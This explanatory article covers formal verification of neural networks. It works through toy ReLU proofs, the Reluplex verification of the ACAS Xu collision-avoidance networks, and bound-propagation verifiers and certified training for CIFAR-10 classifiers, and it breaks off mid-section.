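# Verification of convolutional neural networks, and why recurrent and reinforcement-learning models have been verified less

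## What verifying a neural network means, and which networks researchers have verified

Verifying a trained neural network means trying to prove that it behaves correctly for every input in a stated set, not only for the inputs somebody has tested. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces the first attempts to the early 2000s, when researchers had aircraft systems in mind. Interest grew sharply after 2014, when researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could make a good classifier give a wrong answer. Most work since then has tried to prove that a small change to an image does not change a network's classification of it.

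As a typical example, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green when a single pixel is changed to green. They grant that the example is arguably artificial. Still, testing cannot settle whether any small change of pixels, anywhere in the picture, would alter the network's answer.

Testing every possible change is impossible in practice even for a much smaller picture. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test collection, are 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures. If each pixel can stay the same or change by one brightness level in either direction, there are 3^784 possible pictures, or about 10^374. A verifier has to cover all of them with one argument instead of running the network on each.

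### What counts as a proof

A specification consists of a set X of allowed inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. Treat the network as a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. The network meets the specification if

for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

This general form can express more than robustness. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) lists fairness among the properties one can formalise, for example that a loan decision should not depend on the applicant's gender. A slightly different formula is needed to express that a small network always gives the same answer as a large one and could therefore replace it. Leofante and colleagues found only one paper on comparing networks this way, while most of the literature they reviewed used the input-output form above.

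Local robustness fits the form directly. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Fix an image x₀ whose correct class is c, and a number ε that limits the change. Then

X = {x : ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε}

Y = {y : y_c > y_j for every other class j}

The L∞ distance in the first line is the largest change to any single pixel, so X holds every image in which no pixel has changed by more than ε. Such a set is usually called a perturbation ball. Other possible distances include L2, the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L0, the number of pixels changed. L∞ is the usual choice. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) compares 39 verification methods, 27 of which accept L∞.

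The choice affects how useful a proof is. Turning one pixel green can change that pixel a lot, so the doctored traffic light may well lie outside a small L∞ ball, and a proof for the ball would not rule out an error on it. A proof for one photograph also doesn't apply to others, so researchers repeat the check on many test images. They report the certified accuracy, which is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that the verifier has proved stable throughout the ball.

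Bollig argues that to prove the classifier recognises traffic lights, someone would first have to define mathematically which pictures show a traffic light (his example is dogs and cats), and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Robustness avoids this problem because defining it requires only one labelled image and a distance.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang use a toy network that is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two output scores. Its activation function, the nonlinear step after each weighted sum, is the ReLU: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network computes

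z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = ReLU(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = ReLU(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

At the input (1, 0) the scores are 4 and −9, so class 1 has the higher score. The same is true for every input within ε = 0.4. In that square, x₁ is at least 0.6 and x₂ is at least −0.4, so z₁ is at least 0.2. Since z₂ cannot be negative, z₃ is also at least 0.2. Hence y₁ is at least 0.2 and y₂ is at most −0.4, which proves that class 1 has the higher score for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square.

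Now let ε be 1. The square includes the point (0, 0), where both scores are 0. Neither class has the higher score there, so the specification is false. But (0, 0) is the only point in the square that violates it, so someone who tests a million random points will almost certainly miss it and conclude that the specification holds.

An attack does better than random testing because it searches, typically by following the slope of the scores towards inputs where the winning margin shrinks. On the toy network, this leads towards (0, 0). A successful attack refutes the specification, but a failed one is inconclusive because a stronger attack might have succeeded. So accuracy under attack, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly after a given set of attacks, is only an upper limit on its true robustness. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*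 (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) likewise reserves the word "verification" for techniques with provable guarantees, though it accepts weaker, statistical guarantees with a stated tolerance for error.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "unknown".

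The toy network shows how that happens when ε = 0.6. The property is true, but a verifier that tracks only ranges, as the earlier argument did, cannot prove it. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ can be as low as −0.2, so their ranges guarantee only that z₁ and z₂ are at least 0. Splitting the square in two makes a proof possible. Where x₂ is positive or zero, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.4; where x₂ is negative, x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.4. In both cases z₃ is at least 0.4, so the network outputs class 1. A verifier that keeps splitting until it has decided every case can be complete.

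For networks built from ReLUs, completeness is always possible in principle. Each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input through, and both cases are linear. Bollig uses this to prove that an algorithm can decide any specification written with linear inequalities. But a network with n ReLUs can have 2^n combinations of cases, and the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all instances efficiently. As a result, according to Meng and colleagues, designers of verifiers in practice give up soundness, completeness or reasonable speed. Designers of early tools gave up speed, while later designers more often gave up completeness.

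Urban and Miné (2021) point out in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* that complete verifiers typically reason about exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results at every step. A proof about exact numbers is therefore not strictly sound for the program that runs.

### Feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and policies

In a feed-forward network, signals pass once from input to output. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b and applies an activation function σ:

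x ↦ σ(Ax + b)

The network is a chain of such layers. If every neuron connects to every neuron in the previous layer, the network is fully connected and is also known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP).

A convolutional network (CNN) is a feed-forward network that applies the same small filter at every position of an image. A convolutional layer uses the same formula as a fully connected one, but, as Bollig notes, the missing connections are set to 0 and certain neurons share their weights. For example, a 3 by 3 filter that slides over a 784-pixel MNIST digit and produces an output of the same size has nine weights. Written out as a matrix, the layer has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, of which at most 7,056 differ from zero. A method for fully connected networks can therefore handle convolutional ones in principle, but a tool that ignores the repetition does a great deal of unnecessary computation.

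A recurrent network (RNN) has a loop. It takes in a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the samples of a sound recording, and carries a hidden state h from each step to the next:

hₜ = σ(A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ + b)

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, and its final output can depend on all the earlier inputs. If the length of the sequence is known, one can unroll the network, which means writing it out as a feed-forward network with one copy of the layer per step. The problem then becomes verifying a feed-forward network, but that network grows with the length of the sequence.

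A policy is the function π by which a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, chooses an action aₜ from its current observation oₜ:

aₜ = π(oₜ)

The environment then moves to a new state, which produces the next observation. "Policy" describes a role rather than an architecture, unlike "convolutional" or "recurrent". Huang and colleagues observe that most deep reinforcement-learning systems store their policy in a feed-forward network. For a single observation, researchers can therefore analyse such a policy like a classifier and prove, for instance, that a small sensor error does not change the chosen action.

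People usually want to know about a policy's behavior over time, such as whether the car stays on the road. That depends on a long series of actions, each of which changes what the policy observes next. The policy and its environment form a closed loop, so a proof about the loop needs some description of the environment as well as of the network. The specification is also harder to write. Bollig gives the example of a controller that must bring a system variable back below a critical threshold soon after the variable reaches it. This requirement combines arithmetic with time, and the simple form "for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y" cannot express timing unless one first unrolls the loop over a fixed number of steps.

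### How uneven the research has been

People who discuss the imbalance often say "CNN" where "feed-forward network" would be more accurate, since the divide is between networks without loops and everything else. Many of the verified networks contain no convolution. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella presented what Urban and Miné count as the first formal verification method for neural networks, and tried it on a fully connected network with one hidden layer of three neurons. The networks of ACAS Xu, an experimental collision-avoidance system for drones that became a standard test case, are also fully connected. Meng and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most existing studies still verified only multilayer perceptrons, which are fully connected, and that some had extended their methods to convolutional networks.

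The surveys agree on that divide. Huang and colleagues reviewed 202 papers, most of them published after 2017, on verification, testing, attacks and interpretability. They concluded that most effort had gone to feed-forward networks, with image classification as one of the main tasks. They cited a few attacks on reinforcement-learning models and recurrent networks, but noted less work on verifying, testing and interpreting them.

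Leofante and colleagues limited their survey to feed-forward networks, so the absence of recurrent networks from their overview table is weak evidence about how many papers existed. The table sorts 17 papers by type of network, and the types differ in details such as whether the method can handle pooling, a step that condenses neighbouring values into one. The table is better evidence about convolutional networks. Leofante and colleagues knew of only one method that handled convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling and softmax layers together, the usual layers of an image classifier. As late as 2018, even verification of complete convolutional classifiers was rare, at least among the solver-based methods that the survey covers.

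Three years later, verification had advanced for convolutional networks but hardly at all for recurrent ones. Urban and Miné describe some forty methods for verifying neural networks, of which at least a dozen explicitly support convolutional layers and two support recurrent networks. One of the two, POPQORN, computes guaranteed limits on the outputs of recurrent networks, including LSTMs, a widely used type with multiplicative gates. The other unrolls a recurrent ReLU network for as many steps as the property requires, and its developers demonstrated it on a single use case. Urban and Miné end their review by calling for methods that support more diverse structures, such as recurrent networks.

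Closed-loop systems are nearly as rare in that review. One early method verified a controller for the textbook problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart, but it could handle only a few unrolled steps and very basic safety properties.

We can't tell from the counts whether policies have received as little attention as recurrent networks, because the categories overlap. Meng and colleagues compare 39 methods, including ReachNN and a simulation-guided method by Weiming Xiang and colleagues, which both target physical systems controlled by a neural network. The survey lists these two as verifiers of MLPs, which is also correct, but anyone counting papers by architecture would count them as work on feed-forward networks and not on policies. The 39 methods also give no information about recurrent networks, because Meng and colleagues chose to discuss only MLPs.

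A larger count, from the systematic review *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), similarly gives no ratio between the model families. The review identified 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and grouped them under six themes: robustness, uncertainty, explainability, verification, safe reinforcement learning and direct certification. Safe reinforcement learning has its own theme, which suggests a literature of some size, but much work under that name concerns how to train an agent safely rather than how to prove something about the finished policy. Papers on recurrent classifiers have no theme of their own and could fall under robustness or verification.

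Even if the count is accurate, whether two recurrent methods out of forty reflects neglect or a sensible allocation of effort depends on how common recurrent networks were in safety-critical products at the time, which none of these surveys measures. Counting papers also gives the same weight to a method tried on three neurons as to one that handles hundreds of thousands. The benchmarks of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, are easier to interpret on this point because they include the networks themselves, whose architecture anyone can inspect.

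The surveys are also getting old, and the subject has broadened since. Meng and colleagues already cited first attempts to verify recurrent networks, graph networks and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. Bollig's 2026 lecture notes have a chapter each on feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and transformers. The notes are about theory, though, and don't show that tools for recurrent networks or transformers work at a useful size.

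## ACAS Xu: exact verification of aircraft collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS X is a family of systems that detect an approaching aircraft and recommend a manoeuvre. About once a second, ACAS Xu issues one of five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left or weak right (turning at 1.5 degrees per second), or strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). In 2017, a neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu became the first well-known case of exact verification of networks built for a real task.

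### From a table to 45 networks

The networks did not learn by trial and reward. Engineers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain outcomes. They then used dynamic programming, which works out the best action in each state from the value of the states that can follow, to fill a table with a score for every advisory in every state. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, list the seven variables that define a state:

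- the distance ρ to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the angle θ at which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ, also relative to the aircraft's own
- the two speeds, v_own and v_int
- the time τ until the aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The table has 120 million grid points with five scores each. Even after the engineers had reduced it by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 GB, too much for the older computers that aviation authorities have already certified. A neural network trained to imitate the table needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. The engineers therefore replaced this network with 45 small ones, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. Each takes the other five variables as inputs and returns five scores.

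Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an early prototype of these networks in *Reluplex*. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Developers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points.

### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second. According to property 3, the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

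if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,

then y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Property 8 concerns an intruder behind and to the right that flies in roughly the same direction, with plenty of time before vertical separation is lost. If the previous advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat it or output "clear of conflict":

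if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, 600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200 and 600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200,

then min(y_clear, y_weak left) ≤ min(y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Each ACAS Xu input is a physical quantity with its own meaning, unlike a pixel, so an engineer can specify the right answer for a whole region of states. Property 8, for example, covers every distance up to ten nautical miles.

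### How Reluplex works

Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", searches for a violation, which is an input in the allowed region whose scores break the required condition. For property 3, a violation is an input for which y_clear is no higher than any of the other four scores. If no violation exists, the property is true.

The solver represents each ReLU by two variables, b for the weighted sum that enters it and f for its output. The weighted sums are then linear equations, and the input region and the violation are linear inequalities. Only the 300 conditions f = max(0, b) are nonlinear.

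Reluplex handles the linear part with the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The algorithm gives every variable a value. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the algorithm moves it back and adjusts another variable in the same equation to compensate. This may push another variable out of range, so the process repeats. If a variable is out of range and no other variable in its equation can move to compensate, the constraints have no solution.

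Reluplex also lets f and max(0, b) differ temporarily. Once all variables are in range, it picks a ReLU where they differ, changes b or f to make them equal, and returns to the simplex steps.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to know whether some x between 0 and 1 gives a y between 0.5 and 1. In slightly simplified form, the search runs as follows:

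1. All variables start at 0. The output y is too low, so the solver raises it to 0.5.
2. Since y = f₁ + f₂, the solver raises f₁ to 0.5. The linear constraints now hold, but f₁ is 0.5 while max(0, b₁) is still 0.
3. The solver repairs this ReLU by raising b₁ to 0.5.
4. Since b₁ = x and b₂ = −x, x becomes 0.5 and b₂ becomes −0.5. The second ReLU correctly outputs 0, so x = 0.5 is a solution.

Repairs do not always succeed, because fixing one ReLU can break another. After five repairs of the same ReLU, the solver splits the problem into two cases, each with linear constraints on that ReLU: either b is at least 0 and f = b, or b is at most 0 and f = 0.

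Checking whether any x between −0.2 and 0.2 gives y ≥ 0.3 in the same network requires a split. Each ReLU can output up to 0.2, so the ranges alone would allow y to reach 0.4. Splitting on the first ReLU gives two cases. If b₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y = x ≤ 0.2. If b₁ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0 and y = −x ≤ 0.2. Neither case allows y ≥ 0.3, so no such input exists.

In this example, one split also settled the other ReLU. Katz and colleagues found that on the aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often tightened the ranges enough to fix all the rest. Trying every combination would mean 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. For property 8, the solver needed 116,697 splits, nested at most 69 deep.

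Reluplex is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. The program used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, checked the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and recomputed its equations if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not guarantee soundness.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a hint that lets someone check it quickly. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it. Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, into network verification. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

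Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Two small pieces of network, called gadgets, then do the logic:

not x = 1 − x

x₁ or x₂ or x₃ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

The "or" gadget outputs 0 if all three inputs are 0. If one or more inputs are 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and the gadget outputs exactly 1. The outputs for m clauses therefore add up to m only if every clause is true, so a verifier that can tell whether the network ever outputs m can also tell whether the formula can be satisfied.

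The inputs of a network are real numbers, though, and three inputs of 1/3 would also make the "or" gadget output 1. The translation needs another gadget that admits only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that the one in the original proof admits every value in between as well. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

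which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues repaired the same flaw differently in an extended version of their paper.

The other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP, also had a gap. Katz and colleagues used the violating input as the certificate without showing that it can always be written with a polynomial number of digits. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) instead uses a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Given that list, only linear constraints remain, which known algorithms can solve in polynomial time. The paper derives the missing limit on the size of the input from the same argument.

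The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number is fixed, but it is NP-hard if the number is unlimited, even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. We can't infer from this worst-case result how long a verifier will take on the 45 aircraft networks.

### Running times in 2017 and 2026

Katz and colleagues checked some properties on many of the networks and others on only one, for a total of 171 cases. The hours below are totals for the finished cases.

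| Property | Networks | Proved | Refuted | Unfinished | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" is at most 1500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, moving away: not "clear" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
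| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

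The 166 finished cases took about ten days of computing. That was slow, but earlier dedicated tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. On eight simpler problems about two of the networks, the best general-purpose solver solved three within the limit of four hours per problem, while Reluplex solved all eight in under two minutes each.

A property can be refuted because either the network or the specification is wrong. The 35 counterexamples to property 2 arose because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so they attributed the mistake to the specification. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a mistake in the network, since it contradicted the original table. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

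These cases are now a standard benchmark. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 cases. It adds 15 to the original 171 because the competition checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. Each tool had 116 seconds per case. Three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) solved all 186, including the five that Reluplex had left unfinished. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

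Some of the improvement is due to hardware, since all three tools ran on machines with a graphics processor. But nnenum solved 183 cases without one, although it received a penalty for one answer. Better algorithms clearly matter as well, above all bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits layer by layer and reduces the need to split cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that combines an attack with bound propagation and never splits, solved 92 of the 186 cases, so roughly half of the benchmark is easy by current standards.

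### What the proofs cover

The networks verified in this early success are fully connected rather than convolutional, and they implement a policy. Each has about 13,000 parameters and takes five inputs rather than an image.

But the proofs check each of the policy's decisions separately, as if it were a classifier. A network can satisfy property 3 and the aircraft may still collide. At the speeds the property specifies, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they cover the 1,800 feet between them in less than a second. An aircraft that began a strong turn at once would move only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Ruling out a collision would require showing that the aircraft never get into this position, which depends on the earlier advisories and on how the aircraft respond to them. Each advisory also determines which of the 45 networks produces the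 next one.

Katz and colleagues left this problem for future work. They suggested combining Reluplex with an existing analysis that had looked for regions of states where collisions cannot occur under a table-based ACAS X controller. An unconditional proof that the aircraft never collide is probably impossible. Julian and colleagues simulated ten million encounters with sensor noise, using networks slightly smaller than the verified ones. Near mid-air collisions occurred in about 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. Anyone proving safety over whole flights would therefore have to specify the starting positions and amount of sensor error for which the system keeps the aircraft apart.

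## CIFAR-10 classifiers: proving robustness by bounding and splitting

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and trucks. A classifier for these pictures has 3,072 inputs, three colour values for each of 32 by 32 pixels, compared with five inputs for the aircraft networks. For these classifiers, researchers go back to proving local robustness, mostly with ε set to 2/255 or 8/255, so each colour value can move by up to 2 or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

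Reluplex searches for a violation and splits the problem when it stops making progress. Today's leading verifiers first compute guaranteed limits on the network's scores. Sometimes these limits are enough to settle the question, and the verifiers split the problem only where the limits are too loose. The best known is α,β-CROWN, named after two sets of numbers it tunes to tighten the limits.

### Convolutions as sparse linear maps

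Before its ReLU, a convolutional layer computes z = Wx + b, like a fully connected layer, but most entries of W are zero. For example, sliding a filter with weights p and q along a row of four pixels, x₁ to x₄, gives px₁ + qx₂, px₂ + qx₃ and px₃ + qx₄. Multiplying the pixels by a matrix with rows (p, q, 0, 0), (0, p, q, 0) and (0, 0, p, q) gives the same three numbers.

A convolution can be written as multiplication by a matrix W. Bounds that hold for any W therefore hold for convolutions, so methods for fully connected networks apply without a new proof. To save time and memory, a verifier can slide the filter over the image instead of building the matrix.

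The methods below also need the entrywise absolute value of W, which is applied by sliding the filter with its minus signs removed, and the transpose of W, which deep-learning software already applies when it computes gradients. Tools still differ in how well they exploit the zeros in W. Ladner and colleagues report that in 2026 the developers of the verifier nnenum were still reducing the memory that convolutions use.

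### Interval bounds

The following network is small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The task is to prove that y is always below 2.5. The claim is true, since y never exceeds 2, but the verifier has to prove it without trying every input.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes ranges through the network one layer at a time. If the inputs of a layer lie within r of a centre c, the weighted sums z = Wx + b have

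centre Wc + b and maximum deviation |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range. In the example, both sums range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. That limit is valid but too loose to prove the property.

IBP treats the two neurons as independent, but they can never both output 2, because the first reaches 2 only if x₂ = 1 and the second only if x₂ = −1. Such errors accumulate with depth. Suppose the absolute values of each neuron's weights add up to 2 and no ReLU clips any values. After seven layers, IBP's bound on a deviation of 2/255 has grown 128-fold, from about 0.008 to about 1. However, IBP takes little more computation than running the network twice.

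### Linear relaxation and backward substitution

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The ReLU gets in the way because it isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the ReLU passes z through unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it outputs 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is called unstable, and the verifier uses

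αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. Every lower line with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the graph.

CROWN, a method from 2018, combines these lines by working backwards from the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, describe the procedure, which for an image classifier runs as follows:

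1. Take the margin between the correct class and one other class, and write it as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU by a line. For a lower limit on the margin, use the lower line where the ReLU has a positive weight and the upper line where it has a negative weight.
3. Replace each z by the weighted sum that produced it, which expresses the margin in terms of the previous layer.
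4. Repeat until only the inputs remain. The margin is then at least a·x + k, for some list of weights a and some constant k.
5. Compute the lowest value of this expression in the perturbation ball around the photograph x₀, which is a·x₀ + k − ε(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|).

If the result is positive, no image in the ball can make the network score the other class higher. On CIFAR-10, the verifier repeats this check for each of the nine other classes. It also needs lower and upper bounds, l and u, for every unstable neuron, which it computes with interval arithmetic or by first running the same procedure on that neuron.

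For the worked example we want an upper limit, and both ReLUs have positive weights, so only the upper lines matter. With l = −2 and u = 2, each upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two x₂ terms cancel, which intervals could not achieve. The limit falls from 4 to 3, still above 2.5.

### Tuning α

The slope α doesn't affect that calculation, but it matters when we compute an upper limit for an expression that subtracts a ReLU. For example, x₁ + x₂ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is never positive. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives an upper limit of (1 − α)(x₁ + x₂), which can be as high as 2 with α = 0 but is exactly 0 with α = 1.

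In other places α = 0 is better. For a lower limit on y in the worked example, α = 0 for both neurons gives 0, the true minimum. α = 1 for both gives 2x₁, which can be as low as −2.

The best slope therefore depends on the rest of the network, and the verifier searches for it by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. Each unstable neuron can have its own α. Any value between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, so stopping the search early leaves the limit looser but still valid.

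### Splitting neurons and the multipliers β

In the worked example, no choice of slopes brings the limit below 3, so the verifier splits the first neuron, as Reluplex would, and computes new limits for each side.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the first ReLU outputs 0. Then y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which settles this side.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the first ReLU passes its input through. Then y ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which settles nothing.

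So it splits the second neuron, but only on the side that is still open.

- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and y = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

All three remaining cases have a limit of 2, so y is always below 2.5. This procedure is called branch and bound. Like Reluplex, it is complete and can need a huge number of splits in the worst case, but good limits let it finish many branches early. Verifiers of small controllers often split the input region instead. For images, verifiers usually split neurons, because halving the range of each of 3,072 inputs once would create 2^3072 boxes.

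After a split, backward substitution still takes the highest or lowest value over the whole square, including points on the wrong side of the split. This causes no problem in this example, but it would if the second neuron received 2x₁ + x₂. On the side where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, backward substitution would still use the highest value of 2x₁ + x₂ in the square, which is 3 at the point (1, 1), even though that point is not on this side.

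Older verifiers handed the condition to a linear-programming solver, which is accurate but slow and hard to run on a graphics processor. Wang and colleagues build it into the limit instead. On this side, −β(x₁ + x₂) is zero or positive for every β ≥ 0, so adding it cannot make an upper limit invalid:

2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2x₁ + x₂ − β(x₁ + x₂).

With β = 0, the right-hand side can reach 3. With β = 1, it equals x₁, which is at most 1, the correct limit for this side. β is called a Lagrange multiplier. The verifier has one for every split neuron and tunes them together with the slopes α, and the resulting limits are again always valid. The multipliers also help it discard branches whose conditions contradict each other instead of splitting them further.

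These calculations are all matrix operations and gradients, so a graphics processor can work on many branches at once. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues found their method up to about 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver. Most of the speedup comes from running many quick steps in parallel, but the limits can also be tighter because the method can improve l and u for the hidden neurons during the search.

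The order of the splits matters too. One common rule estimates how much each split would improve the limit, and another computes the limits for a few promising splits before choosing one. Later versions of α,β-CROWN add cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that hold for the real network but exclude some combinations that the straight lines allow. In 2025, its developers added Clip-and-Verify, which removes parts of a branch that need no further checking. According to their description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, this can greatly reduce the number of branches.

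### Training networks that a verifier can certify

Even so, these tools fail on most networks not trained with verification in mind. Adversarial training, the usual way to make a classifier robust, alters each training picture to fool the network and trains the network to classify the altered picture correctly. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained CIFAR-10 networks this way and ran α,β-CROWN on them with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, but it could not verify any of the first ten pictures.

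Certified training makes the verifier's limits part of the training objective. An ordinary classifier learns by reducing a loss, which is large when the margins mⱼ between the correct class and the others are small or negative:

loss = log(1 + Σⱼ exp(−mⱼ)).

Sven Gowal and colleagues, who developed IBP training, put the lowest margins that the intervals allow into this formula. The result is at least as high as the loss on the worst picture in the ball, so reducing it lowers the upper limit on that loss. Once all these lowest margins are positive, the network is provably robust for the original picture.

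Training on this loss from the start is unstable, so Gowal and colleagues gradually increased ε over hundreds of passes through the data while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss. The resulting networks are easy to verify but classify clean images poorly, because intervals overestimate how much the outputs can change, and training penalizes the network for changes that cannot happen.

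MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, mixes the interval loss with the loss on an attacked picture:

loss = λ · (interval loss) + (1 − λ) · (attack loss).

The attack loss is usually lower than the true worst-case loss, since the attack may miss the worst picture, while the interval loss is usually higher. Suppose there are two classes, the attack finds a margin of 0.5, and the intervals allow a margin as low as −1. The attack loss is then 0.47 and the interval loss is 1.31, and the true worst-case loss lies between them. With a weight of λ = 0.05 on the interval loss, the training loss is 0.52.

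This mixture is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't weaken the final proof, because a sound verifier checks the network after training. The weight λ does, however, control a compromise between accuracy on clean pictures and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues varied the corresponding weight in a related method between 0.0005 and 0.05. Lowering it improved clean accuracy throughout, while certified accuracy improved at first and then collapsed below a certain point.

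### Why looser limits can train better networks

In most experiments, training with linear relaxations has done worse than training with intervals, even though linear relaxations give tighter bounds and so estimate the worst case more accurately. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations from earlier research.

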